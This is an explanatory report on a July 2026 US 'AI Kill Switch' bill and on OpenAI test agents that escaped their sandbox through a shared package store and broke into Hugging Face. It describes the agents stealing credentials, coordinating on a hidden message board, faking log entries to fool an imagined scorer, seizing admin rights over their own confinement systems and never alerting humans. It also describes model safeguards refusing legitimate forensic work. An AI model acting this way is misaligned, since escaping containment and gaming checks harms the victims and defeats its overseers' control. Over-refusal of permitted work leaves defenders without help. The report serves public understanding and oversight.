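# The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 and the incidents behind it

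## What was reported in July 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is a bill in the US House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a working way to slow, suspend or shut them down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Lieu's office, explains the bill. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

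News outlets outside the United States reported both stories within a day, with some details slightly changed. They said American lawmakers were preparing an "AI emergency shutdown" bill, but the bill has a different name, and Lieu and Moran had already introduced it by the time most of these reports appeared. The outlets also said that OpenAI's agents (AI models that work through a task on their own) had gone out of control, and that American models had refused to help against them. The break-in did happen, and safeguards on an American model obstructed Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, but the company still shut the attackers out.

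### Models, agents and safeguards

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it is called inference, in which chips use the weights to compute output text from input text. Stopping inference stops the model from acting, but the file remains, so someone can start the model again.

OpenAI and its main American competitors mostly keep their weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Ted Lieu meant such models when he spoke of "advanced closed-weight models" in a television interview, reproduced in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an example, and Hugging Face could run it on its own machines without permission.

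An agent is a model with tools and a task that takes many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats, often with no person approving each step. At Hugging Face, this loop produced tens of thousands of automated actions over a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Developers test AI models' risky abilities in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from the internet and other systems. Lieu's *AI is already too powerful* (2026) describes a sealed environment with no internet access. *Модели OpenAI взломали сервисы Hugging Face во время теста* (2026), from the Russian-language service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, more carefully describes outside access as "strictly limited". The looser definition is more useful here because even a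 narrow connection to the outside gives a model something to attack.

Safeguards, or guardrails, are the measures a provider uses to block dangerous requests. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and filters screen what users send and what the model sends back. Both the training and the filters respond mainly to content, and a request to explain how an attack worked can look very much like a request for help with one.

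### The Russian item that carried both claims

Both claims appear in a short item dated July 24, 2026 from Agentstvo Politicheskikh Novostei (Agency of Political News, APN). *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026) opens with a Pew Research Center survey on the question in its headline, which begins "What Americans think about leadership in the AI race". It then has one paragraph on the bill and three on the break-in.

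APN is a Russian political news and opinion site that prominently features nationalist writers such as Konstantin Krylov. Its AI items are unsigned digests of links. APN relied on the Russian technology site 3DNews for both the bill and the break-in, so its coverage is poor independent evidence of either. 3DNews was itself retelling other reports, though APN's version preserves most of their content.

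| What APN reported | Verdict |
|---|---|
| US lawmakers have prepared a bill "on emergency shutdown of AI" | Partly right: the bill is real, but it has another name and its sponsors had introduced it the day before. |
| Democrats and Republicans both support it | Right: it has one sponsor from each party. |
| The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to shut down or restrict their systems | Right: this is the bill's central power. |
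| Fewer than 10 deaths, or less than $100 million in losses, would not count as loss of control | Unsupported: APN drew this conclusion itself, from a garbled list. |
| Out-of-control OpenAI agents carried out the whole attack on Hugging Face | Right: Hugging Face and OpenAI both confirmed it. |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused to analyze the logs | Partly right: an American model's safeguards did block the work, but Hugging Face did not name the model in its disclosure. |
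| China's GLM 5.2 shut off the intruders and restored the network | Unsupported: Hugging Face cut off the attacker itself and used GLM 5.2 to study the logs. |

Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), based on the bill's text, lists loss of control as a separate trigger. Other triggers are conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, and attempts by an AI to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown. APN quoted a sentence in which "loss of control" covers deaths, economic damage and attempts to hide shutdown mechanisms, and mistakenly inferred that a model which kills nine people is still legally under control. The Hugging Face break-in, which helped to prompt the bill, killed nobody. On APN's reading the bill would almost certainly not cover it, but on Politico's reading that is at least an open question.

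Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate the attack, although APN described the model as a defender. The Stack reported that the company's team ran the model on its own infrastructure to go through more than 17,000 log entries recording what the attacker had already done. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) credits the company with cutting off the attacker and hardening the system. AI did play a part in the defense. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a triage system built on a language model.

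Nothing supports the further suggestion in "refused to help against them" that one American model declined to act against another. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not yet know which model had powered the attack, so it could hardly have told a chatbot. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." By APN's own account, OpenAI had removed the safeguards from the attacking models for its test, and the safeguards that hindered the responders were another company's.

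Two other APN items are easy to confuse with this one. On July 21, APN's *В США разработали очень умную модель искусственного интеллекта* (2026) described a different OpenAI model, designed for long tasks, which the company switched off after the model found a way out of its environment and onto the internet. That item also relies on 3DNews, and it mentions neither the bill nor the refusals. APN's August 8 roundup, *За короткое время четыре крупнейших ИИ-разработчика сообщили о потере контроля над ИИ-моделями* (2026), said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Moonshot had reported a loss of control. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) confirms disclosures by the first three and adds British government researchers, but its summary does not mention Moonshot.

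### How "kill switch" became "emergency shutdown"

A kill switch is a control that immediately stops a machine when something goes wrong. Few other languages have an equally short and idiomatic phrase for it, so translators used the closest equivalent, the term for a factory's emergency stop.

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) gave the bill its proper name. The next morning the Chinese portal ifeng retold the story, crediting Reuters, in *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026), which translated the name as 《AI紧急关停法案》, literally "AI emergency shutdown act". In Ukraine, 24 Kanal's *Закон про вимикач ШІ* (2026) drew on Politico, kept the English title and described a bill on "emergency switching-off". The Slovene magazine Monitor did much the same in *ZDA za umetno inteligenco želijo izklop v sili* (2026). APN put the Russian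 phrase in quotation marks after the word for "bill", which makes it look like an official title.

English-language writers also used the bill's name loosely. The website 0dev, in *US Lawmakers Propose AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Agent Breaks Containment*, calls it the "AI Emergency Stop Act". This looks like a translation back from Chinese, though that can't be confirmed. The other coverage mentions no bill by that name. Сизов (2026), in *«Аварійний вимикач» на базі штучного інтелекту може бути не таким простим*, mentions a separate bill with a similar name, proposed by Republican Senator John Kennedy, which is easy to confuse with this one.

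The word "preparing" comes from coverage that preceded the bill's introduction. Politico saw the text early and wrote that the bill was "slated to be introduced on Thursday." That evening, SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) still described lawmakers as "preparing to introduce" it. 24 Kanal's headline described a law in preparation, but the article below it described a bill already before Congress. The television channel Zvezda gave Russian readers a correct account on the day of the introduction, using the verb "introduced" in *В США внесли законопроект о регулировании работы ИИ при угрозе ущерба* (2026).

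### What "introduced" means, and who would give the order

The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists H.R. 9917 as "Introduced in House" in the second session of the 119th Congress. A bill is introduced without a vote. A member of the House submits the text, the clerk gives it a number, and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. To become law, the bill must then pass the House and the Senate in identical form and be signed by the president or survive a veto. Most bills never leave committee. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

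H.R. 9917 would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would run the bill's scheme. CISA helps federal agencies and companies that operate infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines defend their networks. It can give binding instructions to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly warns, advises and shares information with private companies, so running a scheme for switching off a company's main product would be a considerable change of role.

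The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department is included partly because, a month before the bill, it had used a law written for exports to act against two AI models.

### Events from June to November 2026

Some of the earliest incidents came to light last, so the order of the headlines is a bad guide to the order of events.

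- June: The Commerce Department uses export law against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic.
- July 11 to 13: OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face reports the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and attributes it, "end to end", to an autonomous AI agent system of unknown origin.
- July 21: OpenAI says the models were its own.
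- July 23: Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. A White House official tells Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, is monitoring the incident.
- August 1: RFE/RL (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI has found further escapes from its sandboxes. One source says that none of those agents seems to have left OpenAI's network.
- August 5: OpenAI researchers say that weeks before the break-in the agents had worked together to exploit a flaw in the company's own testing infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).
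- Late August: Two new investigations add detail about the breach. By then OpenAI has slowed its development of frontier models, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports.
- September 4: Reuters reveals that back in May a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and made it a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI had learned of this only weeks earlier, according to GNA's *Out-of-control OpenAI agents hijack German website* (2026).
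- Mid-September: Lieu and three other House Democrats ask Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a planned recess and take up AI safety bills, the AI Kill Switch Act among them. InternetUA's *Конгресмени-демократи закликали спікера Джонсона скасувати перерву через ШІ* (2026) carries the story.
- September: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs an order telling state officials to study kill-switch rules of their own.
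- November 3: The United States holds midterm elections. The House had planned to stay away until November 9, which would leave the bill less than two months before the Congress ends.

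## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 2026, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face followed its July 16 disclosure with a detailed timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates to July 27. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The third account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research,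 which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

These accounts aren't fully independent, since the reviewers worked from records that OpenAI gave them. But the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and the accounts agree on the order of events and mostly agree on the hour when each one happened.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. SecureLayer7's *HuggingFace AI agent intrusion* points out that academics built it, led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, although early reports attributed it to OpenAI. Each task gives an agent a program and identifies a vulnerability in it. The agent must build a working attack from that vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions forbid getting the flag any other way.

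Some of the tasks probably have no solution. Before July, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of them, or 22%. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at roughly 30 to 40%. If that estimate is right, models must have been getting correct flags on some impossible tasks before July, presumably by cheating.

In its first statement on the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately run the models without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to estimate the most they could do. The agents also lacked two other protections that come with OpenAI's products, which are standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky commands before they run. When OpenAI later repeated the test with its production instructions and tools, the models' tendency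 to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. This result is preliminary and reflects well on OpenAI's products, but it suggests that the company could have kept some of the safeguards and still run the test.

The sandbox had no direct internet connection. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet, and it was the only place that thousands of supposedly isolated agents shared.

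Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research prototype, an unreleased model that only a few OpenAI staff used, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The prototype is about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI first called the prototype a "pre-release model", then said on July 28 that it had never intended to release it. The Sol agents mostly followed the prototype agents. One Sol agent used a method that other agents had already found to run code on a different Hugging Face machine, and another copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset.

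### Notes in the package store, May to early July

The behavior behind the attack goes back at least to May, when OpenAI was training several research models, including the prototype. On May 8, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that was missing a protein database file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent had written in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, that this would probably not work.

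On May 13 other agents found such notes and began adding their own, which turned the store into a message board. They didn't need to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By May 26, partly with tips from the board, they had also found a vulnerability that let them reach the internet through the store. Also on May 26, in unrelated work, agents used six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but its agents were already misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

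On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Their traffic crashed it on July 4. OpenAI's security staff then found the intrusion, closed the route they knew about and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the message board. One internal team had already noticed the board in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand its significance. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

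Erasing the board did not undo what the prototype had learned. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Part of that training took place while the board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later searched the training records and found that, as one of the prototype's training runs went on, agents increasingly shared data with each other in unapproved ways and probed their surroundings. In one example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive score.

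### From a new message board to Hugging Face, July 8 to 11

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. On July 8 some of them regained internet access through a new weakness in the rebuilt store. Others found that they could create folders there and read one another's folder names, which let them use the names as a second message board.

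Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to one agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had worked out that its assigned vulnerability could not reveal the flag because the program threw away the relevant output, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

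On July 9 agents took control of a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. The program was running CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym. The agents found no useful answers there, but they gained freer internet access and used the program as their base for what followed.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they guessed that it might hold material about their test. PHASEONE10841 had spotted a restricted CyberGym dataset there and asked on the board for a login. On July 10 another agent found Hugging Face users' credentials, 14 by OpenAI's count, exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Other agents spent the rest of the day opening accounts, requesting access to private datasets and running into Hugging Face's bot checks.

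Early on July 11, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's software disclose internal files when processing it. Those files included credentials for the company's production systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, a Hugging Face machine ran an agent's commands for the first time. The reviewers reconstructed the time as about 16:00 UTC, but one agent recorded it as 17:24.

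### Inside Hugging Face, July 11 to 13

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative control across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They ran code on 41 production workers (the server processes that handle users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a code change, but the change never reached production.

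Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the attack took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks. "Hours" describes only the last stage. Finding a way in took about three days, with hundreds of agents working in parallel by the end.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, the first at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13. The records begin two days before the break-in because the company reconstructed the attack from logs on the agents' outside base, the Modal customer's program. SecureLayer7 estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

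With that much access, the agents could have done serious damage. Hugging Face reports that they opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and read some technical records of searches. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The damage was probably limited more by what the agents were looking for than by any barrier, since they had access to much else.

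The attack had also largely subsided before Hugging Face ended it. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, but they could not identify the process. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

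### What the agents wanted

On July 21 OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they had broken in to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face also concluded from its own logs that the agents were trying to steal the answers instead of doing the work. But the reviewers, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that most of these agents already had a way to get the answers.

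Within an hour of the main board's start, one agent posted that flags could probably be calculated from public material, and another soon confirmed that this worked. But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. One agent that had already seen its calculated flag called itself "poisoned", because it might still fail even if it then made a convincing show of getting the flag the right way. The agents therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

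Hugging Face was one place the agents could look for ways to pass. An AI-run analysis covered 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. It found that 97 wanted the scorer's code, other information about the scorer, or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. When each agent was assigned a single main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The reviewers did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might show how the scorer had treated it. It is fair to say that some of the agents were after the answers, but nearly all of them were after a passing grade.

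OpenAI's version of the test did not have the scorer the agents anticipated. It checked only whether the flag was correct, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had calculated, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents that pulled them off course. Its figures support part of this explanation. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, and the agents that joined in tended to be those with the most room to keep reasoning. The claim that the confluence was rare is harder to accept, because agents had been leaving each other notes since May and current models commonly cheat on tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *Scoop*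 (2026). The July incident was unusual for its scale and because the agents could pool their discoveries.

### How 700 agents came to join

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used the board between July 8 and 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. At the attack's height on July 11, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in, usually soon after they arrived.

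The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. The reviewers found many passages in which agents wrote that they had permission to attack only the test's target, and none in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents held back. One identified the operation as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third had found a way to send email from the Modal program and asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (tricking people). The reviewers judge that ethical doubts only rarely changed what the agents did.

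No agent warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that there was nobody to tell, but none of them looked for a way to report.

The agents also organized themselves more than the reviewers expected. One with a large budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and press them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the others something about the scorer, and several agreed. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The coordination often failed. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one offered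 the others a veto over a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds for replies.

Deception was common, and nearly all of it targeted machines. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying their own records to get past the imagined scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, where the log shows a different command from the one the computer ran. The ones reviewers found were small, obvious tests. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but very rarely about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions are the harmless-sounding labels they gave malicious files and code changes at Hugging Face.

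The review has limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential details, although the reviewers state that no removal mattered to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but had free use of OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents it was studying, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are the most reliable findings because they rest largely on simple searches. Their finding that the agents almost never tried to deceive humans is less reliable, since a model looking for deception by copies of itself could easily miss or ignore subtle cases.

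OpenAI's technical report is less useful for understanding the models' motives than for establishing the technical sequence of events. The critical essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning. That is fair, though OpenAI's shorter account of the same day quotes some. OpenAI had the most complete records of the technical sequence, and Hugging Face's separate logs support its account on the main points.

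### In what sense the agents were out of control

The newspapers' phrase is accurate in some respects. No human at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended. The agents had left the environment built to contain them, and they continued after writing that they did not have permission.

It can also suggest things that did not happen. The models never left OpenAI's computers. Machines at Modal and Hugging Face carried out the models' commands, but the inference that produced those commands ran at OpenAI, and when OpenAI ended an agent's run, that agent was gone. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some agents mistook the errors for maintenance and waited for the service to come back. OpenAI was able to stop the tests once it understood what was happening.

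The agents set out to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, not to pursue a private ambition. But their aims drifted. Agents began to collect credentials and access because these might be useful to "the collective", and one remarked that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Goals also passed from agent to agent. One held off running unauthorized code at Hugging Face, on the grounds that its instructions did not cover it, until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

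After the break-in, between July 13 and 19, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal systems and gained full administrator rights over a research cluster that supported the sandboxes. This was more worrying for OpenAI's own control than the break-in, because it gave the agents some power over the systems meant to confine them. The last steps involved agents running on a different unreleased model, which found forged-credential tools that earlier agents had left behind.

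OpenAI could still be responsible for the break-in even though no person directed the agents. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he sees "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

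### Who noticed first

Hugging Face cut the agents off and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI said on July 21 that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true only in a narrow sense. Its monitoring raised an alert on July 19, but that alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and nobody yet saw a link to Hugging Face.

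According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. In Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

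CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which retells the Reuters report in full, says that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI itself before OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face's own disclosure confirms that it reported the attack to law enforcement, without naming the agency. The story that the FBI alerted OpenAI seems to come from a loose reading of the news. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI did not notice the hacking until after someone had notified the FBI, and Axios repeated this, but that does not mean OpenAI learned of it from the FBI. The FBI declined to comment.

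An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. Sources told Reuters that an agent tried to break out around July 9, that the intrusion ran from July 11 to 13 and that the two companies first discussed it around July 20. OpenAI's report a month later gives nearly the same sequence, but includes the customer inquiry of July 17, which Reuters' sources either did not know about or did not count. Reuters also reported that agents had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's constraints, which may be a garbled account of the message board, and that monitoring systems became disconnected in earlier tests. Those two claims remain less certain than the dates.

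### Other companies and websites

In late July OpenAI said that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. They used one of the four as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed an OpenAI agent had hacked one of Modal's customers. Axios called Modal the second company to be hacked, which overstates it a little, because the agents took over a customer's unprotected program and Modal says that its own platform was not breached.

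The September disclosures concern different agents. Agents had turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, into a message board. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found it in late August while searching the web for traces of unauthorized agents, and counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*. OpenAI replied that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in its report on that incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, criticized the company for keeping quiet about the activity for weeks.

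Days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents had reached at least 12 more sites. Between May and July, agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times, posting links that other agents could use in their own work. They exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also used access keys that people had left exposed online to download crime figures from an FBI statistics site. The figures were public, and the researchers stress that the agents got around limits on bots and did not break into a private FBI database. Agents also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left their queries and one person's access key in a log that anyone could read.

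The researchers believe that these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They had permission to use the web, so they had no sandbox to escape. The link to OpenAI is also weaker for the 12 newer sites, since it rests on investigation by outsiders and the company did not immediately respond to Nolan's questions. But as in the package store in May, agents that were supposed to work alone found a place where they could write and used it to ask each other for help.

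In September, OpenAI still described Hugging Face as the most severe case it had identified, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Nothing found on the other sites was nearly as serious as administrative control of a company's servers. The list may be incomplete, because outside researchers found and disclosed the wiki activity before OpenAI did.

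## Why American models refused to analyze the attack

After locking the agents out on July 13, Hugging Face still had to find out what they had done, and the logs were too long to analyze by hand. Its staff first tried leading commercial models hosted by their developers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company therefore analyzed the logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

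### What the safeguards blocked

The blocked work was forensic analysis, or reconstructing an attack from the traces it left. Hugging Face wanted a timeline, a list of the credentials the agents had touched, and a way to separate real damage from decoys. For this, a model had to read real attack commands, the code the agents had planted, and the messages that controlled the machines they had taken over. Nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that the company asked a model to write an attack or strike back at the intruder.

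Much of this material was unreadable at first because the agents had cut their messages into chunks, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. According to noze's account of Hugging Face's July 27 timeline, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the company recovered after rebuilding the key. So the investigators had to work out how the attacker's tools functioned and copy part of them. Hugging Face complains in the timeline that the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one."

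The company said the models refused "a large part" of the work, so some requests presumably got through. "Refused" can mean that the models themselves declined or that a separate filter stopped the requests before a model could answer, and it is unclear which happened here.

### Which models they were

Hugging Face's first report, on July 16, named no provider. Six days later Willison suggested Anthropic and OpenAI but said he was guessing. The July 27 timeline named Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. APN had named the same two models on July 24, and the timeline confirmed that part of its story. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from the AI newsletter The Batch, also names them, but the evidence is still Hugging Face's own account. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work.

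There is no comparable evidence about OpenAI's GPT models. The Reuters story, carried in Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), mentions GPT-5.6 Sol's protections against hacking requests only as an example of how American companies restrict their models. It does not say that Hugging Face tried Sol. But Hugging Face did write of "providers" in the plural, so there may be a second company that it has not named.

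Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In principle, a blocked user still gets an answer. But Hugging Face lists both Opus and Fable among the models that refused, so this fallback evidently did not help with much of the work.

### Why a filter confuses investigators with attackers

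Suppose an investigator pastes a malicious dataset file into a chatbot and asks what it does and why one step failed. An attacker debugging the same file could send the same request. A filter that sees only the text has to treat both requests alike, so the provider can't block more attackers without also blocking more investigators.

Investigators don't gain much by explaining who they are. Reuters notes that in recent AI-enabled breaches, the attackers had tricked models into believing they were doing defensive work. Context such as old timestamps in a log can suggest an investigation rather than a plan, but an attacker can add timestamps too. Hugging Face's case was also unusually hard because the company was submitting dangerous material in bulk.

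Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, separate programs that judge whether a request is dangerous, and deliberately sets them to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin" and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When the model came out in June, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal," CyberScoop reported.

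Anthropic's own definitions permitted Hugging Face's work. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company classes malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign, but its classifiers can still block such requests when they do not look clearly safe. In June, before the break-in, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 was sending his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. longform.social carries his account, along with Anthropic's estimate that such rerouting happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. That estimate is compatible with Lee's experience because it covers all users, most of whom never ask the model about malware.

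Anthropic also had a recent reason to be careful. In June the US government had blocked distribution of Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past the model's cybersecurity restrictions. A month later the complaint was that the same model's restrictions were too tight.

### What GLM-5.2 did and did not do

Hugging Face staff used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needs less memory than the full model, to work out the agents' scrambling scheme, decode the hidden code and build a tool for browsing the agents' records. In the timeline passages that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it deciphered most of the scrambled material. It estimates that using AI cut the log analysis from days to hours.

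Running the model locally also protected sensitive data. The logs contained passwords and access tokens that the agents had stolen, some of which may still have worked. Sending the logs to a hosted model would have given those credentials to another company, even if the model had agreed to help. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so neither the credentials nor the attack data left the company.

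Many reports gave GLM-5.2 a larger role. Reuters wrote that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model "to rein in a rogue agent." Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company had used GLM-5.2 both to detect the attack and to study it. A language model did help with detection, but Hugging Face did not identify it in its disclosure. Several security tools had also picked up signs of the attack, but nobody connected them or raised the alarm urgently enough.

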